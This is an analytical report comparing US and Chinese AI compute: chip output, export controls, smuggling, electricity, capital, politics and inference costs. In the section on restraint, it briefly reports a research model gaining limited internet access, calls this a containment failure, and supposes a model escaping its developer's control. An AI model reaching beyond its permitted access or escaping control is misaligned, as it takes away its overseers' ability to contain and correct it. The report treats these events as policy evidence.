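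CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is about right for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, where the gap is nearly 200 to one. It can't be true of Huawei's total output, because a hundred times 880,000 is 88 million, nearly four times what Nvidia will make in 2026.

Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, also design AI chips. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese AI compute production. On that assumption, all Chinese makers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, still less than 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Some of the other companies' growth may reduce Huawei's output, since they compete with it for the same memory.

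In September 2026, Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). The 960DT, intended for training, is now due three quarters earlier than planned. But Huawei also admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), and launching a chip earlier does not increase the supply of memory or wafers.

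Huawei aims to double performance per chip with each of its next two generations. Nvidia is improving faster, and Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about sevenfold on paper to 17.5-fold in 2027. The Ascend 970 is likely to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, and it is due in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived.

### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced chips and certain chipmaking tools to China. A year later, it tightened the chip limits and restricted more types of tool, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* sets out. It also extended the tool controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. In December 2024, it added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

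The next attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule, was much broader. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as a way of deciding who around the world could get advanced chips and models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Meanwhile, Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington required licences for it too in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips over the next three months. When Washington agreed in July to allow sales again, Beijing restricted H20 imports because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

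In January 2026, Washington eased its policy on selling China H200-class chips, which are far better than the H20. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials would consider applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal. Exporters have to show that American customers have enough supply, submit the chips to testing in the United States and check who will use them. IFP estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. But Beijing can still refuse them, as the H20 episode showed.

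### Smuggling

Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways. First, it took the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists had alleged were diverted or missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many each sold, which gave 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the figure of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

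The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median guess is that about a quarter is detected. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

Trade records support the view that smuggling is extensive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with $3 billion of smuggled chips. Investigators can trace only a small part of such totals to individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. It used a limited set of records and thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher.

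### Rented chips and the November rule

Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips without importing them. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad.

This complicates the White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "banned" chips in Thailand. Chris McGuire, who relayed the claim in his interview with Froman, didn't say how many chips there were or who owned them. Ordinary renting would probably have been legal, but a Chinese-owned company in Thailand would have needed a licence to obtain the chips, under a requirement dating from November 2023.

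On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that this requirement still applied. But Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes that data centres holding unlicensed chips could keep using them until further notice. If the White House is right, Moonshot's training run shows that the controls made the company go abroad for chips but were easy to get around once it did.

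The rule of 19 November requires licences for data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters also need licences to send advanced American chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. The rule also makes it harder for chip manufacturers to accept orders from unapproved designers, which could prevent another purchase like Huawei's from TSMC.

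Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. That would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. A lab's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months and six months old if it releases every year, so Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months.

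A complete cutoff is the worst case, though. The rule covers only "significant" compute, the government can grant licences, and Chinese companies may find new intermediaries. But in November some Asian data centres were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which suggests they expected the rule to have some effect.

### The case that the shortage will end

Huawei's supporters think US export controls have created the industry they were supposed to hold back. TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* (2025) forecast that imported chips' share of China's AI server market would fall from 63 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2025, while Chinese suppliers' share would rise to 40 percent. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power by April 2026. This happened partly because Nvidia could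 sell so little there, so a larger Chinese share doesn't mean China has enough chips.

In 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei admitted a year later that it could not meet demand, which is evidence against the claim.

IFP disputes that selling American chips to China would slow Chinese chipmaking. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so Nvidia would take few customers from it, and Beijing can reserve part of the market for Chinese companies. This argument is persuasive for the next few years, while Huawei can sell everything it makes. Beijing also restricted Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington had agreed to allow its sale, which weakens the complaint that export controls drive China towards its own chips.

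Chinese chips are becoming more useful. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, says in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The best example is LongCat 2.0, for which Meituan said it had used a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, which examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

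The amount of hardware is believable. If Meituan's chips were about as powerful as Huawei's recent ones, 50,000 of them would equal 25,000 to 40,000 H100s, less than half of what Huawei has at Horinger. Keeping so many chips working together for a whole training run is harder, as DeepSeek found with R2. If Meituan managed it, Chinese software has improved a great deal.

DeepSeek V4 is not a clear second example, because it is uncertain which chips DeepSeek trained it on. The company returned to Nvidia chips for R2, which is a reason not to assume that it trained V4 on Chinese ones. Running on Huawei chips wouldn't show that a model was trained on them, because inference is much less demanding than training.

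Huawei's best hope of catching up comes after 2030. It plans to stack one layer of logic circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Huawei reports that this raised transistor density by 54 percent and cut power use by 41 percent in a 2026 phone chip. China has long experience in assembling and packaging chips, and it can still import most of the tools for bonding two layers.

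The first AI chip to use the technique isn't due until 2030, however, and large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. They produce far more heat, and both layers have to work. At a yield of 70 percent, about half of two-layer stacks would have two working layers, compared with only about one in 70 at a yield of 12 percent. Nvidia also plans to stack its chips from 2028, using a much denser process.

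A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, when China may have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography and American companies may be short of electricity. This doesn't contradict Epoch's forecast, which covers only this decade.

### How long parity would take

If one country has R times as much compute as another, and both stocks grow at steady rates, the time until they are equal is

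years to parity = ln(R) / ln(growth in China / growth in the United States)

Suppose R is 7 and, purely for illustration, that China's stock triples every year while the American stock doubles. China then gains on the United States by a factor of 3 / 2 = 1.5 a year, so parity takes ln(7) / ln(1.5) = 4.8 years. With the 14-to-one ratio from the ownership figures, the same rates give 6.5 years. The growth rates matter much more than the starting gap, since doubling the gap adds less than two years.

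Estimates based on published projections are far less favourable to China.

| Basis | Starting ratio | China's growth divided by American growth | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: China triples, United States doubles | 7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Europe 2031: China's share rises from 11 to 15 percent by 2031 | 7 | 1.07 | 27 |
| Epoch AI: Huawei with Chinese high-bandwidth memory against Nvidia | 100 in 2028 | 1.4 | 13, counted from 2028 |
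| Epoch AI: Huawei's optimistic output for 2030, with 2.5-fold growth elsewhere | 26 in 2026 | About 0.8 | Never |

Europe 2031's calculation assumes that the United States grows as fast as the rest of the world outside China. Both of Epoch's calculations compare yearly output. Total chip stocks would take longer to become equal because the leader would still have the chips it had already bought.

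In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers expand greatly and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would mean roughly doubling its output every year from 2026. But the computing power of chips sold worldwide has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, Huawei would fall further behind even in this scenario.

American growth may not continue at that pace. If a shortage of electricity held the United States to 1.5-fold growth a year while China's stock doubled each year, a sevenfold gap would close in 6.8 years, even without a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking. Those rates are illustrative too, but they show why China's chances of closing the gap depend on American construction as well as on its own factories.

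Imports could shorten the wait faster. CFR estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The formula is based on steady growth, so it doesn't account for such a jump. The jump would depend on Washington granting the licences and Beijing letting companies use the chips.

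## Whether the United States can keep building: electricity, capital and politics

American companies can buy far more AI chips than Chinese ones can, but they need data centers and electricity to run those chips. The American lead in compute therefore depends on utilities, lenders and local governments as well as on chip supply. China, by contrast, has plenty of electricity but too few good chips to use it.

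### The slowest step

A large data centre needs land, permits, cooling equipment, chips and about as much electricity as a city. Most of that electricity comes from the grid through high-voltage lines and transformers, which lower the voltage to a level the building can use. Before approving a connection, the grid operator studies whether the new demand would overload the system. Power plants also have to generate the extra electricity.

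Finding power for a data centre is harder than constructing the building. A typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once its developer has permits, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). In August 2026, developers were still looking for power for roughly 600 gigawatts of proposed American projects and had signed construction or supply agreements with utilities for only 183 gigawatts, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, which calls access to electricity the biggest obstacle. Developers will leave much of the 600 gigawatts unbuilt, because they often apply in several regions at once and then choose the best site. But even the 183 gigawatts is about six times what all American data centres drew in 2025.

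Goldman's analysts say shortages of labour and parts are the most common causes of delay. The two accounts are consistent if power determines which projects can start, and workers and parts determine how fast they finish. Fortune (2026) describes a shortage of electricians and line workers, which affects both data centres and the power system that supplies them because they compete for the same people.

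New power plants can take much longer to build than data centres. The SunZia wind farms in New Mexico, the country's largest, opened this spring after roughly a decade of work. Gas plants can run day and night, which suits data centres, but few are about to open. Developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, of which only 6.3 gigawatts was gas, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). By the end of June they had finished about 28 gigawatts of solar, batteries, onshore wind and gas, according to Climate Solutions News' *Solar and Batteries Dominate the 368 US Power Plants Built This Year* (2026). EIA's list of planned plants suggests that large numbers of gas plants won't open until the last years of the decade.

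Some companies are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by producing their own power. Google bought the energy company Intersect Power, as Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports. A private power plant reduces the need for that connection but still takes equipment and electricians to build.

The federal government is trying to speed up the connections. On 18 June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to reform or justify the way they connect large users, according to Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs*. PJM, whose grid covers parts of the Mid-Atlantic, Midwest and South, wanted the right to cut power to large users that didn't bring new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland,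 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, which would still be a long wait on top of 18 months of construction (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

### How much will get built

Goldman expects power demand from American data centres to rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 41 in 2026 and 66 in 2027. These figures already allow for delays, since Goldman assumes that about 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year, and 50 percent of that scheduled over two years, will open on time.

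Even so, the 2027 forecast looks high. The research firm IIR Energy expected roughly 37 gigawatts to open that year, but by 4 August developers hadn't begun clearing land for about 20 of those. The median project takes 18 months from land clearing to opening. At that pace, one started on 5 August would open in February 2028. Another firm, SynMax, expects completions in 2027 to reach only the low 20s of gigawatts.

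An extra 35 gigawatts of data centres running all year would use about 307 terawatt-hours (TWh). In January, EIA forecast that American generation for all purposes would grow by 1.1 percent in 2026 and 2.6 percent in 2027, or about 160 TWh over the two years. The 35-gigawatt forecast and EIA's can both be right only if many of the data centres open late in 2027 or other customers use less.

These are delays to a very fast expansion. American companies added 8.5 gigawatts of data centres in 2025, so 22 gigawatts in 2027 would be more than two and a half times as much. If Goldman is right about 2026 and SynMax about 2027, total capacity would grow from about 45 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 81 two years later, or 1.34-fold a year. That is well below the 2.5-fold yearly growth Epoch AI found in the computing power of chips sold worldwide. To match that growth, American companies would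 have to nearly double the computing they get from each watt every year, or give AI a rapidly growing share of their data centres. They will do some of both, but electricity could well slow the growth of American compute.

The shortage also varies by region. Goldman thinks the Mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest may have to turn some data centres away, while Texas and Georgia have enough new generation coming. But the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, lists Texas's grid among those at high risk of having too little reserve power, according to Utility Dive. NERC is looking ten years ahead and Goldman only to 2027, which may explain the difference.

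NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, 24 percent above the 2025 peak, with data centres responsible for most of the increase. According to Power Magazine, the forecast counts only projects with development commitments. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* says slow approvals, connection delays and supply chain problems threaten the new power plants needed to meet this demand. *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026) argues that the danger is smaller, partly because utilities overestimate demand and partly because regions can import power from one another.

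NERC expects higher demand this winter in 21 of the 23 regions it assessed, though it also thinks supply has improved (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026) reports that FERC found more generation than last year but a smaller margin for error. In an emergency, grid operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to switch data centres to their backup generators. If data centres agreed to make this switch routinely, the grid could connect more of them without waiting for new plants, because shortages usually last only hours.

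### Comparing China's construction with America's

Dan Wang writes in a Hoover Institution essay that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 and the United States roughly 200. Official figures support him. EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) shows American capacity rising from 1,116 gigawatts at the end of 2020 to 1,297 in April 2026. Chinese capacity rose from 2,200 gigawatts at the end of 2020 (Mysteel Global, *China 2020 coal-fuelled power capacity falls below 50%*) to 4,160 at the end of October 2026 (Yicai, *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%*, 2026).

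| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, end of 2020 | 1,116 GW | 2,200 GW |
| Capacity, latest in 2026 | 1,297 GW (April) | 4,160 GW (October) |
| Increase | 182 GW | 1,960 GW |
| Solar and wind within the increase | 154 GW | 1,510 GW |
| Change in coal, gas and other thermal capacity | Down 18 GW | Up more than 250 GW by end of 2025 |
| Growth in yearly electricity generation since 2019 | 221 TWh | More than 2,500 TWh |

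China had 4,010 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of May, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026), so it added about 150 gigawatts in the next five months, while the United States took more than five years to add 182.

Capacity figures exaggerate what solar and wind contribute, because they give the most a plant can produce at one moment. Solar panels produce nothing at night. According to figures in Utility Dive, American solar farms generated 296 TWh in 2025, about a quarter of what they would have made at full power all year. In China, solar and wind were 47 percent of capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22 percent of that year's electricity, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Batteries, which make up a quarter of the American capacity increase, store electricity but don't generate it.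 The United States had nearly 52 gigawatts of them by mid-2026, according to EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026).

The same distortion appears in China's totals. Between 2020 and 2025, its capacity grew by 77 percent, but its electricity use grew by only 38 percent. RenewEconomy reported use of 7,511 TWh for 2020, and S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) gives 10,368 TWh for 2025.

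Wang's ten-to-one ratio still holds after this correction, because solar and wind also make up most of the American additions. Electricity generation, a measure that excludes idle panels, has grown about 11 times as much in China as in the United States since 2019, according to JPMorganChase. China also kept adding plants that can run at night. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reports that the country's thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew from 1,250 gigawatts to just over 1,500 by the end of 2025, and Wang counts 39 nuclear plants under construction in China and none in the United States.

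Most of China's new electricity goes to factories, homes and other users, so the increase doesn't measure its AI construction. China does have spare power, though. Yicai reports that the country's generating capacity grew 10.9 percent in the year to October, while generation at its larger plants rose only 1.8 percent in the first ten months. The average plant ran for 2,406 of the 7,296 hours in those ten months, which is a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year before.

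The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) cites the index as saying that China's reserve margin, the amount by which capacity exceeds peak demand, has never fallen below 80 percent. That figure may overstate China's spare capacity if it counts solar panels that can't generate power on a winter evening, but even half that margin would leave ample room for data centres.

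### What spare electricity can buy

A country's usable AI compute depends on whichever it runs out of first, chips or power:

usable compute = performance per chip × the smaller of (chips available) and (power available / power per chip)

China has enough electricity to tolerate inefficient chips. Suppose a Chinese chip does half as much computing per watt as an American one, roughly the disadvantage implied by Europe 2031's figures. To match an American data centre that uses one gigawatt, a Chinese company would need two. At China's average price of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the second gigawatt would cost about $700 million a year, which is a lot for one company but a small part of the $98 billion that Chinese firms spent on AI in 2025.

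China can't use electricity to replace chips it doesn't have. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and would need about 39 million to match Nvidia's output that year.

China's cheap electricity is also less of an advantage than it looks. Electricity averages $0.18 per kilowatt-hour in the United States and about $0.08 in China. But if Chinese chips need twice as much electricity for the same work, Chinese data centres effectively pay $0.16 for the work American chips do with one kilowatt-hour. Data centres around Dallas pay $0.06 to $0.08, so their electricity for the same work would cost about half as much or less.

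If American companies have more chips than they can power, adding another million would not increase their computing capacity. Replacing old chips with ones that do more computing per watt would, and American companies get the best new chips first.

China's electricity would become much more valuable if the chip shortage eased. JPMorganChase cites a BloombergNEF forecast that China will add more than 3.4 terawatts of capacity by 2030, nearly six times the American total. Chinese companies could start using any new chips while American companies were still waiting for grid connections. Relaxing export controls would therefore be harder to undo than the number of exported chips suggests.

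### Money

American firms spent five times as much on AI as Chinese firms in 2025, $490 billion against $98 billion, by J.P. Morgan Research's estimates. The gap is wider by other measures. The OECD, as quoted by JPMorganChase, estimates that the United States attracted 75 percent of the world's venture capital for AI and China 5 percent. Stanford's AI Index puts private investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one.

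The fivefold figure is the best guide to construction because it measures capital spending, including what large companies pay for out of their own profits. The 23-to-one ratio measures private investment and, as Stanford acknowledges, probably understates China's total because Beijing also funds AI through state-backed funds. China has less capital for AI, but chip supply limits it more, since a Chinese company with another $10 billion still couldn't legally import Nvidia's best chips.

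American investors are still willing to fund more building. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares closed their first day 17 percent higher, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The sale raised almost as much as all Chinese firms spent on AI in 2025. The share price fell below $83 within a week, then climbed to about 45 percent above it by 4 December, Fortune reported.

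The sale shows how much one American laboratory can raise when investors are confident, but not that the spending will pay for itself. JPMorganChase notes that AI capital spending exceeds AI revenue in both countries, and that companies are borrowing more to fund it. J.P. Morgan Research expects technology companies to account for 4 percent of bond issuance in 2026 and 10 percent by 2030, which it calls "manageable". Debt makes a disappointment more dangerous because a company has to repay its lenders even if its data centres earn less than it hoped, whereas it doesn't have to repay shareholders who lose money.

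A fall in funding would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI sooner than Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which could keep building from their profits, though perhaps more slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips and would have to cut training or serve fewer customers unless their revenue covered the rent. The country would still have the chips already installed. If American companies bought no more for two years while China's stock doubled each year, a sevenfold American lead in compute would shrink to 1.75-fold.

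The model lead could disappear much faster, since it is only a few months long. If an American laboratory delayed its next training run by six months for lack of money, a Chinese competitor could catch up, even though American companies would still own most of the world's compute. A crash might also make American chip companies push harder for permission to sell to China, because they would have lost customers at home.

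China isn't safe from a downturn either. JPMorganChase says the cost of staying competitive has already led some Chinese companies to move away from releasing open models. Beijing also limits their access to foreign money. Manus, a company that made AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it. Beijing then barred Manus's founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale. State funding might be steadier than private investment in a crash, but it couldn't easily replace foreign buyers willing to pay Silicon Valley prices.

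Money also can't guarantee that the best researchers will come. The AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had dropped 89 percent since 2017, mostly in the last year. This gives reason to doubt Wang's claim that American pay and compute keep attracting talent, although a count of scholars may miss engineers whom companies hire directly.

### Opposition at home

Seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, according to a May 2026 Gallup survey cited by JPMorganChase. Many worry about electricity bills and local resources. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) reports that local opposition and shortages of workers and equipment now threaten even prominent projects backed by large technology companies.

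It is hard to say how much construction community opposition has stopped. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centres planned for 2026 would be late. Sightline named community opposition as a cause, alongside power and equipment, but didn't separate their effects, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes the figures as worldwide. When a town refuses a data centre, the developer may build it somewhere else. But developers need sites with spare power, so refusals in a few places that have it could hold back construction more than the same number of refusals elsewhere.

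Some members of Congress want to restrict AI development itself. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine. That ban would directly affect the US lead, since Anthropic hopes AI-assisted research could make the lead self-reinforcing.

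The White House prefers voluntary measures. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Two weeks later, the administration said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those commitments are unlikely to slow a laboratory much. A federal pause also looks unlikely while Trump is president. Local decisions about land and power are a more immediate threat to American construction.

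### Whether restraint costs the lead

OpenAI slowed its own work in autumn 2026, although no law required it to. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

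People who see restraint as a disadvantage can point to the eleven-day delay, which is about an eighth of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured on 3 December. OpenAI also says its stricter requirements are slowing releases generally, and small delays to every model add up. On this view, a company that delays its releases makes it easier for a Chinese laboratory to pass it, and no American rule can bind that laboratory.

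But the American lead depends on whichever American company is ahead. Anthropic and Google could continue working while OpenAI paused, so the country lost less than OpenAI did. A federal pause would stop all of them. If Chinese companies kept their usual pace, a six-month pause could erase the three-to-five-month lead. They might need somewhat longer, since they would have no new American models to learn from, but they could still catch up.

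The same arithmetic supports the opposite argument, that a lead makes restraint easier. A company several months ahead can spend two weeks repairing its safeguards and still be ahead. If its lead were only two weeks, it would lose first place by making the same repair, and its managers would be under pressure to skip it. This is why Chris McGuire wants a wider lead before Washington writes safety rules.

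In both arguments, time spent on safety reduces the lead. They differ on what the lead is for, and the second fails if no company is willing to use any of its lead for safety work, because being ahead then brings no safety benefit. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that companies will use a little of their lead this way, though the pauses lasted days or weeks and followed specific problems.

Restraint can also protect the lead. A model that escaped its developer's control and caused serious damage would strengthen the case for the ban that Sanders wants and give towns another reason to refuse data centres. Spending eleven days fixing a containment failure delays a developer much less than a national pause after an accident would.

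## What it costs to run models, new and old

Many people who doubt that the American lead matters point to price. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), Chan says Chinese models give users "something like 90% of the capabilities of an American model" for much less money. This is true for some models and some jobs but not others. The cost of running a model depends on its design, who runs it, which chips they use, and how many customers they serve at once.

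### What goes into the cost of a token

A model first reads the whole input, then writes its answer one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates what each stage takes for Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Chips can calculate while they move data, so the slower of the two jobs sets the pace:

time = the larger of (time to calculate) and (time to move data from memory)

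When the model is reading, the chips process thousands of tokens together, and calculating takes longer than fetching the model's weights from memory. When it is writing, the chips have to fetch the weights again for every new token. K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so each fetch takes about 0.9 milliseconds, whether the rack is writing for one user or for hundreds.

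Serving many users together, called batching, therefore saves a lot of money. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch's formula for the time to serve B users is

milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The rack generates about 1,150 tokens a second with one user and about 667,000 with 869 users, so each token costs roughly 1/580 as much at the higher load. Beyond that point, computation becomes the bottleneck and adding users no longer lowers the cost per token. Real racks are slower, and measurements led Epoch to cut its estimate for a full rack by more than a third. Even so, a free model that someone downloads is cheap to run only if enough people use it.

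Long conversations raise the cost again. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and the chips have to fetch each user's results separately, so batching doesn't reduce the fetching per user. Epoch estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could together generate 20 billion tokens a second for 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million for 128,000-token inputs.

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation needed for each token. Kimi K3, for example, has 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights. For each token it uses 16 of them, and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, which cuts the arithmetic about 27-fold. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need any of the experts, as *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) explains.

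A busy server also ends up fetching nearly all of them. By a formula in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the average share of experts in use with b users is

1 − (1 − 16/896)^b

K3 has to fetch 64 percent of its experts from memory with 56 users and 97 percent with 200. Each expert still serves only one user in 56 on average. By the measure in *The qs Inequality* (2026), K3 would need 56 times as many users as a conventional model to get as much work out of each fetch. Models like K3 therefore suit large services much better than a company running a private copy for its own staff.

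Caching saves money when a customer resends the same text, because the provider can reuse stored results instead of processing the text again. This matters most for agents, which resend the whole history of a job at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, about 97 percent of tokens were input.

Chips usually add more to the cost of running a model than electricity does. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou 2026), an article on how Chinese companies set their prices, uses a rent of $8.99 an hour for one Nvidia B300. If the chip and its cooling draw two kilowatts, electricity at the American average of $0.18 per kilowatt-hour costs 36 cents an hour, or 4 percent of the rent.

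Power is a larger share of the cost for a company that owns its chips than for one that rents them. A $40,000 B300 that lasts five years costs about 91 cents an hour, before buildings, networking and interest. Its owner would save 20 cents an hour at Chinese electricity prices, but using Chinese chips, which are less efficient, would cancel most of that saving.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

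In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the best-value models, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year. To see how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, whose prices should be close to their running costs because any host can sell them. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they found that algorithmic efficiency improved threefold each year. Competition between closed models explained some of the rest.

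Other estimates vary widely. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales on OpenRouter. An Oxford paper also called *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses list prices from 86 providers and cites a much faster estimate by Emberson and Roodman.

| Estimate | Period | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Since 2023 | Lowest cost of completing a task | About 13-fold |
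| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a given test score, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | Price per token at fixed capability, weighted by use | 3.4-fold (71 percent) |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Price per token at fixed capability, all models on sale | 1.7-fold (40 percent) |

The fastest rates of price decline track the best-value model at each date, while Zhu's index also includes models that are poor value. A buyer who shops around should therefore do better than Zhu's average, but one who stays with the same model may save nothing, because nearly all of the decline comes from new models. Zhang and colleagues found that the list prices of existing models changed in only 3.5 percent of weeks, and that increases were about as common as decreases for important models.

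The decline also comes in bursts. Zhu found no decline between January and July 2026 and could not establish that the cost of a finished task had fallen, though data on tokens per task were thin. The index stops just before a round of price cuts. At the end of August, Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI would cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5.

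Meanwhile, using the newest and best model has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost has risen 3- to 18-fold a year because frontier models have grown and now reason at greater length before answering.

### Work that an older model can do

Customers with routine work no longer have to wait long for a cheap model to match an earlier flagship. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), the cheapest tier of models now matches the flagships of one quarter earlier on most tests of agentic and professional work.

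Even in a specialised field, the newest model may be worth its price on only a minority of questions. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), which tests models on analog circuit design, found that they could reliably answer nearly two-thirds of its questions for about a cent each. A score of about 88 percent cost less than $3 for 150 answers, and a score of 95 percent cost about $8. The best score any model achieved was 3.5 points higher and cost another $20.

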